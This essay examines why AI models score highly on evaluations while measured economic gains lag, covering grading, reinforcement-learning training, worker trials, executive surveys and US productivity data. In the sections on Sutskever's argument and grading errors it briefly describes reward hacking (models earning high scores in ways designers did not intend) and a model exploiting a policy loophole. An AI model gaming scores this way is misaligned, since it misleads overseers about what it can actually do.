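# Why AI models score well on evaluations while their economic impact lags

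## What an evaluation score says and what economic impact means

An evaluation, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which AI developers and outside testers use to measure what a model can do. Scores on some of the hardest benchmarks have risen quickly. The best result on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The visible effects at work have looked much smaller. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the mismatch "one of the very confusing things about the models" in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. In a July 2026 interview, *Grant Sanderson*, Patel wondered whether AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in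 mathematics, and still leave many ordinary tasks in the economy to people. AI solved one that September, and in late October Todd wrote that no large effects on GDP or employment had yet appeared.

### How an evaluation produces a score

Most of the terms here come from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at a task is a trial. A grader scores each trial, and the evaluator averages the scores over all tasks.

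In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming evaluation, the model is given the code of a public software project and a reported bug, and it edits the code to fix the bug. A program then runs the project's tests. The attempt passes only if the tests that failed before the edit now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do. Nobody reads the code to judge whether a colleague would want to maintain it.

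Automatic grading, which checks an answer against an expected pattern, is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a good answer that does not match the pattern. A second language model can instead mark the work against written criteria. This works better for open-ended tasks, but the marks are less consistent. Expert human review remains the standard for calibrating both methods, and it is slow and expensive.

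Grading errors can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. Anthropic describes a simulated airline task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had planned for, but the grader marked it as a failure. In another evaluation, some tests required a file to be in a location that the instructions didn't specify.

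An evaluation score also depends on the software around the model. To act on a computer, a model needs an agent harness, software that passes it instructions, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. The evaluator tests the model and harness together, so a firm that puts the same model inside its own software may get a different success rate. Scores for two models may also cover different sets of tasks. When OpenAI compared its GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work in November 2026, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The leaderboard had dropped nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable.

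### What a score of 80% means

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly. In the narrowest sense, its 80% score means that it got these questions right, in this software, under this scoring rule. Most people want to conclude that the model would get about 80% of similar questions right. The US standards agency NIST calls the first measure "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy" in *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Estimating generalized accuracy means treating the 200 questions as a sample, which here gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. A second model that scores 84% might therefore be no better on the wider population of questions.

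More questions would shrink that margin, but they would not show whether success at this kind of question carries over to another kind. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging evaluations, gives the example of whether a model that excels at International Mathematical Olympiad problems also solves textbook linear algebra problems accurately when they come in different formats. It calls this external validity and distinguishes it from construct validity, which concerns whether Olympiad problems measure all of reasoning, and only reasoning.

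An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. Two models could both score 80% on a 200-question test. Model A always solves the same 160 questions and never solves the other 40, while Model B has an 80% chance of solving any question on each attempt. If both models get the same randomly chosen question three times, A has an 80% chance of getting it right every time, while B's chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Users can learn which jobs not to give A, but they can't do this with B because it is equally likely to fail on any question.

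Real evaluations contain milder versions of both patterns. NIST looked at two sets of tasks on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, and their success varied more from question to question. On problems about whether a logical argument was valid, they were less consistent on any one question, and their success varied less from question to question.

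Evaluators measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do. For model B, pass@10 is above 99.9% and pass^10 is about 11%. Which measure matters depends on the job. A programmer who can test ten candidate fixes needs only one that works, so pass@*k* is the relevant measure, but a customer-service desk needs pass^*k* because every answer has to be right.

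Some recent evaluations use stricter scoring rules. OpenAI reported that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts, and in a legal evaluation a single material error, such as an invented citation, reduces a submission's score to zero, according to IBTimes UK. A score of 62.5% under a strict rule can reflect more dependable work than 90% on a more lenient test.

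### How developers train a current model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped write, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples, mostly text for a language model. The model predicts what comes next, and when it is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has learned a great deal about language and the world but that developers have not yet shaped for particular work.

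Much of the shaping comes from reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever scored well more likely. The task, the tools and the grader together make up an RL environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give examples of these environments. In a copy of a spreadsheet program, the model builds a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares it with a reference answer. In an imitation of a holiday-rental site, the model looks for the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

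The method needs tasks of the right difficulty. If all attempts at a task fail or all succeed, the algorithm has nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached around 70%.

Training also needs a score. Developers started with mathematics and programming because a program can check the results. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that a model can learn from its mistakes in mathematics because answers are right or wrong. Developers have since extended training to office work such as expense reports and customer databases. But quality is harder to score than correctness. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a programming task may pass the tests, while some are much better engineered.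 Training does not reward better engineering unless the grader can detect it.

Prime Intellect, which runs a public library of reinforcement learning environments, describes environments and evaluations of agents as "basically the same thing", since both consist of a dataset, a harness and scoring rules. The practical difference is that training uses the scores to change the model's weights. The skills developers can train most directly are therefore also the ones evaluators can measure most easily, and this would be true even if no developer looked at benchmarks when choosing what to train on.

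### From a score to a country's productivity

Economic impact here means the change in output, cost or time that results from using AI. Measurements of it for one worker, a firm and a whole economy can differ enormously. It is also different from AI companies' revenue, which is what customers pay for the tools. Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026, but their customers may have gained more or less than they paid.

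A high evaluation score may not mean that a model produces output someone can use. Usable output may not save a worker time, the time saved may not increase a firm's output, and a firm's extra output may not raise a country's productivity.

A model may score well and still produce something the user didn't want. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), found that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. Even usable output saves less time than it seems to, because somebody has to write the request and check the result. An hour saved raises a firm's output per hour only if the worker has something useful to do with it or the firm pays for fewer hours. National figures usually report labour productivity, or output per hour worked, and a firm's gain affects them only in proportion to the firm's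 size. The Tribune reported in *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) that US business output outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.7% that quarter while hours rose at 0.1%, so productivity grew at 3.6%.

Buyers often see only part of this chain. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical company deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports a pass rate of 89% and 32% faster completion of work tickets. Under the usual procedure, the company decides to deploy the assistant, though nobody has checked whether the code is secure or whether junior engineers still learn their trade. The paper also collects 28 real deployments in which systems that tested well disappointed in use. Several involve systems quite unlike today's language models, such as a hospital warning tool that missed 67% of sepsis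 cases. The collection is good evidence that the chain can break early, but weak evidence of how often it does so now.

Here is the whole chain with numbers. All of them are invented.

A hypothetical model scores 80% on an evaluation of short programming tasks, but at a firm that buys it, only half its results are usable because requests are vaguer than those in the evaluation and reviewers are stricter than an automatic grader. One employee works 40 hours a week and has ten such tasks in that time, each of which would take her an hour by hand. She gives them all to the model and spends 15 minutes on each, writing the request and checking the answer, for a total of two and a half hours. The five usable results save her five hours, but she has to do the other five tasks herself. Her net saving is two and a half hours, about 6% of her week.

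Forty of the 100 employees have tasks like this and use the model for them. Together they free 100 of the firm's 4,000 hours. Half of those hours go into extra work that the firm can sell, and the rest go to waiting for approvals and working at a slightly easier pace. The firm's output therefore rises by 1.25%. If firms like this one account for a fifth of the country's output, and nothing changes elsewhere, national productivity rises by 0.25%.

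A gain of that size would be very hard to see in productivity data. US productivity grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Spread over a year, the hypothetical gain would add a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. By comparison, a routine revision by the Bureau raised a single quarter's annualised growth rate by 0.7 points, from 1.4% to 2.1%.

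The employee spends two and a half hours a week on requests and checking, however good the results are. If only two results in ten were usable, she would lose half an hour a week by using the model.

### Four explanations and where each one fits

Sutskever's explanation is targeted training: developers choose RL tasks that resemble the evaluations, the resulting skills generalise poorly, and the loss therefore comes between the score and usable output. (Contamination, the leaking of an evaluation's answers into the training data, would inflate scores at the same point.)

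A rival explanation is that benchmarks leave out much of the job. The tested tasks fill only part of a worker's week, so the loss would come partly at that same step and partly at the next. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026) makes a version of this argument. It says the model comes close to most human experts on tasks done at a computer, but in most jobs using a computer is one task among many.

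Others point to poor reliability and a failure to learn on the job, and would expect the loss to fall between usable output and time saved. Workers who cannot predict a model's errors have to check everything, and they have to repeat last week's corrections if the model does not retain them. The remaining explanation is adoption lag. On this view, workers do save time, but firms are slow to reorganise around it and many have hardly started, so the loss comes in the last two steps of the chain.

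These explanations can all be partly true at once, and the invented firm shows why it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. Suppose better models raise the usable results from five in ten to nine. Or suppose the models stay the same, but twice as many employees use them and the firm finds productive work for every hour they free.

| Change | Usable results in ten | Hours saved per user each week | Users per 100 staff | Freed hours put to use | Gain in national productivity |
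|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | Half | 0.25% |
| Better output | 9 | 6.5 | 40 | Half | 0.65% |
| Fuller adoption | 5 | 2.5 | 80 | All | 1.0% |
| Both | 9 | 6.5 | 80 | All | 2.6% |

In this example, better output alone adds 0.4 percentage points to the original gain, and fuller adoption alone adds 0.75. Together they add 2.35 points, about twice the sum of their separate effects, because the links multiply. Roughly half of the missing gain therefore appears only when the models and the firms both improve.

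## How far measured economic effects trail the scores

Researchers have measured most of the steps from evaluation scores to economic impact, but at different dates and in different groups of people. The scores are more recent and easier to interpret than the figures for workers, firms and countries, so some of the apparent lag is a delay in measurement.

### Scores against forecasts

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

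Scores on individual benchmarks also rose faster than most people expected. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and he was more bullish than most of the panel he had joined. AI reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years ahead of his schedule. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

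Forecasts for 2025 alone had been closer. In a survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters were about right on benchmarks in 2025 but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

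The economic effects trail the scores, but they have kept up with what informed people expected. Most forecasters, Todd among them, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and revenue has beaten most forecasts.

The size of the lag is harder to determine, because no formula converts 94% on FrontierMath into a rate of economic growth, and few people solve research mathematics problems for a living. Evaluations that measure tasks in hours of human work come closer to an economic measure. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a person would need) that the model completes with a given success rate. Most of the forecasters on Todd's panel expected the horizon for 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April.

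In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google released in the autumn of 2026 on their internal AI use. By his account, models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

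Much of that difference may arise because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would take, while an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten still leaves a gap of three or four times. Naam has already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools the models use. Staff may also give harder jobs to better models, so the success rate at a given task length could stay flat even as the models became more useful. The exact ratio therefore deserves little weight, but the direction of the difference is more credible, and it comes from companies whose staff are quick to try AI.

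### What happens to individual workers

METR ran the best-known trial of AI at work between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on projects they already worked on, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), as METR (2026) notes in its report on the follow-up. The developers believed AI had sped them up, and their estimates of its effect on their time were too favorable by about 40 percentage points on average.

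That slowdown is a dated result, measured with the tools of early 2025 on a small group of developers working on code they knew well. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 software projects. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

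Both intervals include zero. But the returning developers' interval overlaps with the first trial's only in the range from 2% to 9% slower, which suggests that the tools or the developers' skill with them had improved.

METR does not trust the size of these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

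A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks AI helps with most. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to two hours each and the other seven to nine hours each, saving her 31% of her time overall. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 10%.

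METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and then struggled to say how long each had taken.

METR concludes that its raw figures probably understate the speedup but are very weak evidence of its size. That seems right, but a developer's refusal to work without AI doesn't by itself prove a large gain, since the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

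Surveys give much larger numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much more valuable the work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Gains in speed and value differ because people take on different tasks once AI makes those tasks quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. That is far faster, but it adds little value if the project didn't much need a dashboard. An employer that wants to know what its staff would produce without AI should therefore ask about value.

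Even the value figures are probably too high. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months covered by METR's trial, which found that developers worked more slowly with AI. The trial studied different people and used different measures, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to be cautious about the twofold increase that respondents reported for March 2026 on the same question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated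 their gains.

There is less evidence outside programming. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, cite a 2025 study in which access to an AI assistant significantly raised the productivity of customer-support agents. But METR notes that, apart from its own two trials, researchers ran the most relevant experiments in 2024 or earlier. The controlled evidence on workers therefore comes from models much weaker than those that scored 94% on FrontierMath.

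New experiments will probably become harder to run, too. As AI improves, doing the comparison tasks without it becomes more burdensome, and participants need higher pay to agree. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which each participant uses AI for all tasks or none. The second design would stop participants from choosing their tasks, but it would make recruiting them even harder.

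Some workers can gain a lot from AI even if the workforce as a whole gains little. Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. If those tasks were of average length and AI cut the time they took by a third, it would have saved 1.9% of working hours. Even if AI had made workers three times as fast at those tasks, it would have saved only 3.8%.

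### What executives report

Executives' own estimates for 2025 were about the same size. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, mostly in the United States, between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked each executive directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also calculated an implied change in productivity by subtracting AI's reported effect on the firm's employment from its reported effect on revenue. For example, a firm that credits AI with 1% more revenue and 0.2% fewer employees has an implied productivity gain of 1.2%.

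| Productivity gain from AI | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, as reported | 1.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| 2025, implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 2026, as expected | 3.0% | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| 2026, implied by expected revenue and employment | 1.8% | 0% | 6.0% |

The means don't show how uneven the gains were. In 2025, at least three quarters of the firms had no implied gain. The figures are also imprecise, because executives chose from ranges and the researchers used the midpoints. An answer of "1 to 5%" became 3%, so a mean of 0.6% could come from one firm in five choosing that range while the rest reported no change. The gap between reported and implied gains remained when the researchers used the ends of the ranges instead.

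Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay. Better service or faster decisions may take time to bring in revenue, and some quality improvements never show up in revenue. They point out that in each of the four sectors they studied, the gain executives reported for 2025 was about equal to the gain implied by the executives' expectations for 2026. This is consistent with improvements in 2025 raising sales in 2026.

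The other possibility is that executives, like METR's developers, overestimate what AI has done. The survey can't settle this, because its figures for 2026 are expectations. The respondents have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales growth a year ahead, and those forecasts can eventually be checked against the firms' accounts. Their estimates of AI's effect can't be checked that way, because accounts don't show what sales would have been without AI.

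The small gains are less puzzling given how little firms spent. The median firm spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026, while the median workforce was 118 people. Among firms that invested at all in 2025, implied gains averaged 0.8% to 1.5% depending on the sector, with the largest in high-skill services and finance.

The researchers also calculated that only about 15% of the implied gains in output per worker came from capital deepening, which is an increase in the capital, such as computers and buildings, available to each worker. Under the standard calculation, if capital earns 30% of a firm's income, 1% more capital per worker raises output per worker by 0.3%. The rest of the growth in output per worker is total factor productivity (TFP). During the computer boom of the 1990s, capital deepening contributed about as much as TFP.

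The share is low partly because firms record an AI subscription as a running cost rather than as capital. The remainder also includes more than efficiency, because Baslandze and colleagues measured revenue. A firm that used AI to charge higher prices would show the same gain as one that used it to produce more.

### What customers pay

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than productivity has by any of these estimates. OpenAI expected to end 2025 with revenue at an annual rate of about $20 billion, and Anthropic's rate had reached almost $7 billion that October, according to Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025). By July 2026 their combined rate was $100 billion, nearly four times as high.

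OpenAI was aiming for $30 billion of revenue over the whole of 2026 and Anthropic for $15 billion. At July's rate, they would together take in more than $45 billion in six months. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had not expected the combined annual rate to reach $90 billion until the end of the year. Todd notes that even the AI 2027 scenario, which describes an especially rapid takeoff, had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at about $65 billion. Todd himself had expected leading AI companies to reach $225 billion by the end of the year, which he now thinks may prove too optimistic.

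This growth is evidence that the models are useful outside tests. Firms do sometimes buy tools that don't work, and they can spend a lot experimenting with new ones. But a fourfold rise in well under a year, to a level this high, suggests that many customers tried the products and then bought more.

AI revenue of $100 billion is less than 1% of what US employers pay in wages and salaries, which is well over $10 trillion a year, and a good part of that revenue comes from customers in other countries. US output is more than $30 trillion a year, so even if every customer were American, they would have to gain over three dollars for each dollar they paid before the benefit amounted to 1% of output. AI revenue can therefore grow very fast while national statistics barely move.

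### National productivity

US productivity statistics have barely moved in the past year, although the headline figures give a different impression. Output per hour grew about 0.9% in the third quarter of 2026. The headline figure of 3.6% was an annual rate, which is how much output per hour would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year.

Quarterly productivity figures are volatile. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put US productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 4.9%, but productivity had risen only 1.9% from a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026).

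The comparison over a full year is steadier. Productivity grew 1.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and that 0.2 percentage point difference is well within the range of an ordinary revision. Over roughly the same period, the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly quadrupled and the best FrontierMath score more than doubled.

A longer comparison looks better for AI. The Tribune reported that productivity had grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson treats the sharp rise and fall during the pandemic as mostly a quirk of measurement and dates the start of the faster growth to the middle of 2022.

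That date makes it hard to credit AI with the whole acceleration. ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, and investment in AI was still small relative to the economy when the acceleration began. Syverson points to another possible cause whose timing fits, which is that Americans started more businesses and changed jobs more often as the pandemic eased. He does not rule out AI as a contributor now, since it could be helping to sustain an acceleration that something else started.

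Weak hiring may also have contributed to the rise in productivity. US employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2.0 million in 2024. The Business Times reported that economists blamed trade and immigration policies, which had reduced both demand for workers and their supply, and that firms investing heavily in AI were unsure how many staff they would need. Productivity rises by definition when output grows and hours hardly change, as in the third quarter of 2026. The figures don't show whether firms managed without new staff because of AI, because they couldn't find any, or because they asked more of existing staff.

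### Building data centres and using AI

AI can also raise measured output before it helps anyone do their job. When a technology company builds a data centre in the United States, statisticians count the construction and the American-made equipment as output in the year of the work, even if the building then stands empty. The benefit from using AI comes later and elsewhere, when a bank or a hospital produces more per hour of work.

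Capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle was $241 billion in 2024 and on course to exceed $400 billion in 2025, according to Understanding AI. Growth depends on the increase, which is about $160 billion, or roughly half a percent of US output. The direct contribution to growth must have been smaller, because some of the spending took place abroad or had nothing to do with AI, and imported chips add nothing to US output when a company buys them.

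The effect on productivity is even smaller. A construction project that adds 1% to output and 1% to hours leaves output per hour unchanged. Building data centres directly raises national productivity only if the people who build and equip them produce more per hour than the average worker. Once the centres are running, they also add to the capital available per hour of work, which raises labour productivity as any other investment would.

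TFP helps to separate these effects because it removes the contribution of extra capital. If the acceleration came only from a larger stock of buildings and machines, it would appear in labour productivity but not in TFP. Syverson says the patterns he describes in labour productivity also hold for TFP, so more capital is not the whole explanation. But TFP is a remainder, which combines any effect of AI with measurement errors and every other change in how well firms use their workers and equipment.

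### Comparing sectors by their use of AI

Another way to look for AI's effect is to check whether productivity has improved most in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson calculated how much each sector's average contribution to national productivity growth changed from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025. A sector's contribution is its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked. He then compared that change with the share of the sector's firms, weighted by employment, that had adopted AI by 2025. Adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and accommodation and food services.

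Sectors that had adopted more AI tended to show a larger improvement, but the relationship was weak enough that chance could explain it. Retail was the main exception, as it had a large acceleration but used little AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance.

Syverson admits that leaving retail out is "thin statistical ice". With so few sectors, dropping the one that fits worst will nearly always improve the result. Retail's acceleration is also evidence that productivity can pick up for reasons unrelated to AI.

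The dates also weaken the comparison, because the later period starts in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT, and includes the whole pandemic. Information and finance firms could move staff to remote work far more easily than restaurants, and they already used more software. Either difference might explain a correlation between AI adoption and faster growth. A comparison starting in 2023 would be more convincing, but it would rely on only a few years of noisy data.

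### How large the lag is

The executives' answers, weighted to represent the whole economy, imply that AI raised productivity by 0.6% in 2025, about a third of the 1.9% by which national productivity grew in the year to the third quarter of 2025. That estimate is possible but probably too high, because a firm that uses AI to win a customer from a competitor reports more revenue while the country produces no more.

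Executives' expectations of AI's effect on productivity in 2026 fit the national data badly. Their weighted forecast is a gain of 1.9%, but productivity grew by only 2.1% in total in the year to the third quarter. If AI had contributed 1.9 points of that, everything else would have contributed only 0.2 points, compared with about 1.5 points a year between 2007 and 2019. Either executives expected too much or much of the gain has not yet reached the statistics.

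If those other sources instead still supply 1.5 points, that leaves about 0.6 points a year for AI. The true contribution could be close to zero, since productivity was already growing this fast before many firms used AI. It could also be more than 0.6 points if the other sources have weakened, or if the statistics miss early gains, as in the theory of the productivity J-curve.

A contribution of 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth would be substantial by historical standards. Syverson calculates that a lasting 0.7-point rise, from 1.5% to 2.2%, would make GDP per person 7% higher after ten years. Productivity growth was nearly 3% during the 1995–2004 boom.

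At the end of 2026, economic effects still lag the scores, but the size of the lag depends on where it is measured. It is smallest in revenue, which has exceeded nearly every forecast. Programmers are probably seeing a real gain by now, though nobody has measured it well. The average firm's gain in 2025 was between about 0.5% and 2%, and the gain in national productivity may be too small to detect. One more strong quarter would do little to change that last judgement, but Syverson expects the case for AI as an important cause to become more plausible the longer the acceleration in productivity lasts.

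## The view that training is aimed at the evaluations

Sutskever's explanation of the lag starts with the fact that developers using RL must choose which tasks to train a model on. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and now runs his own company, Safe Superintelligence. He has seen developers make these choices, but by late 2025 he was partly relying on what he had heard about other companies.

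### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that nobody had to think about which data to use in pretraining, because developers needed all of it. (In practice they filter their text and give some of it more weight, but they still use an enormous range.) In RL, by contrast, somebody has to choose which tasks the model will practise, and a company could build a huge variety of environments. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams that produce new environments and add them to the training mix.

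Those teams want the model to look good when it is released. They know which evaluations people will quote, so they ask what training would help the model do well on them. Sutskever thinks they do this "inadvertently". It can happen without anyone copying test questions or meaning to mislead.

The last step in the argument is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", so training on tasks like those in an evaluation raises the score much more than the model's usefulness. The argument requires both that models generalise poorly and that developers choose training tasks with evaluations in mind. If models generalised well, training aimed at an evaluation would improve their other work too. Poor generalisation alone would give no particular reason for scores to improve more than other work if developers chose tasks without regard to evaluations.

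Sutskever said only that this "could explain a lot of what's going on". The Information was more definite in its report on the interview, writing that researchers use RL to help models ace the evaluations and that this doesn't improve how well the models generalise.

Sutskever's example of the puzzle was a programming session. A user asks the model to fix a bug, and it apologises and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and the two bugs can keep alternating. Sutskever found it hard to understand how a model that passes very hard evaluations could do this. Targeted training may explain it. An evaluation such as SWE-bench Verified gives the model one bug report and checks the result once, so a model trained on similar tasks gets little practice with a user who reports further bugs.

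Sutskever also offered an explanation he called "more whimsical", that RL might make models too single-minded and too unaware of what is around them, so that they fail at basic things. If so, the problem comes from the training method itself, and choosing better tasks would not necessarily fix it.

Sutskever explained the main argument by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

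The first student may be a better programmer after 10,000 hours of practice than before, but an observer can conclude less about the student's talent from the result. A performance that would be a sign of unusual talent after 100 hours could mostly be a sign of practice after 10,000. In the same way, a buyer can infer less about a model's general ability from a high score if the developer trained it heavily on similar tasks.

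Patel replied that the real reward hackers are the researchers who choose the training, because they focus too much on the evaluations. Reward hacking usually means that a model earns a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a public software project. The environment contains the project's code from just before a programmer fixed the bug, along with tools for editing files and running programs. The model reads the bug report and makes eight attempts, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Each attempt can involve thousands of actions, such as opening a file or changing a line. After each attempt, the grader runs the project's tests and awards 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

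If two of the eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above the average and the failures are 0.25 below it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actions in the passing attempts more likely in similar situations and those in the failed attempts less likely. This process repeats many thousands of times with other tasks.

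In this simple form of RL, a single score covers everything the model did in an attempt. If a passing attempt included unnecessary steps, the update makes those steps more likely too. This tends to even out over many attempts, because failed attempts also include unnecessary steps.

One score per attempt also provides very little information. Patel points out in *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn* that pretraining corrects the model at every word, while an RL attempt can run to tens of thousands of words before it receives a pass-or-fail result. That result carries at most one bit of information, when the model passes half the time, and only about 0.14 bits when it passes 2% of the time.

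Developers therefore need a great many tasks. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, note that developers have to construct most RL tasks from scratch. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.)

### Where the evaluations come in

With *n* environments, RL tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

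*J*(*θ*) = *w*₁*R*₁(*θ*) + *w*₂*R*₂(*θ*) + … + *w*ₙ*R*ₙ(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights. *R*₁(*θ*) is the expected reward in the first environment, meaning the average score its grader would give the model's attempts at its tasks. The number *w*₁ is the share of training the developer gives that environment. The shares add to 1, and an environment that nobody builds has a share of zero.

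The training algorithm changes only the model's parameters, *θ*. People decide everything else, including what tasks each environment contains, how its grader works and what share of training it gets.

Evaluations influence the shares people choose, though they don't appear in the formula. A team trains a model on one mix of environments, looks at its evaluation scores, changes the mix and trains again. If the team does this often enough, it is searching for the mix that produces the highest evaluation scores. This targeted training differs from contamination because the model never sees an evaluation question.

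A team can end up aiming its training at evaluations for good reasons. Suppose it can afford one more training environment. It could buy a set of bug-fixing tasks, which a trial run suggests would add five points to a well-known programming score, or tasks in which the model keeps a large project in good order for months, a skill that no public evaluation measures. The long-project tasks might be worth far more to customers, but the team only has evidence that the bug-fixing tasks would help.

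### How much depends on carry-over

How much harm is done by aiming training at the evaluations depends on how far the training carries over to other work. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of tasks like those in an evaluation and 60% of the other work its users want done. Targeted training adds 20 percentage points on the evaluation-like tasks, and a fraction *t* of that gain carries over to the other work.

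The evaluation score rises to 80% whatever *t* is, so the score alone doesn't show how much the model has improved at other work. If *t* is 0.8, success at other work rises by 16 points to 76%, and the score only slightly overstates it. If *t* is 0.2, success at other work rises by only four points, to 64%.

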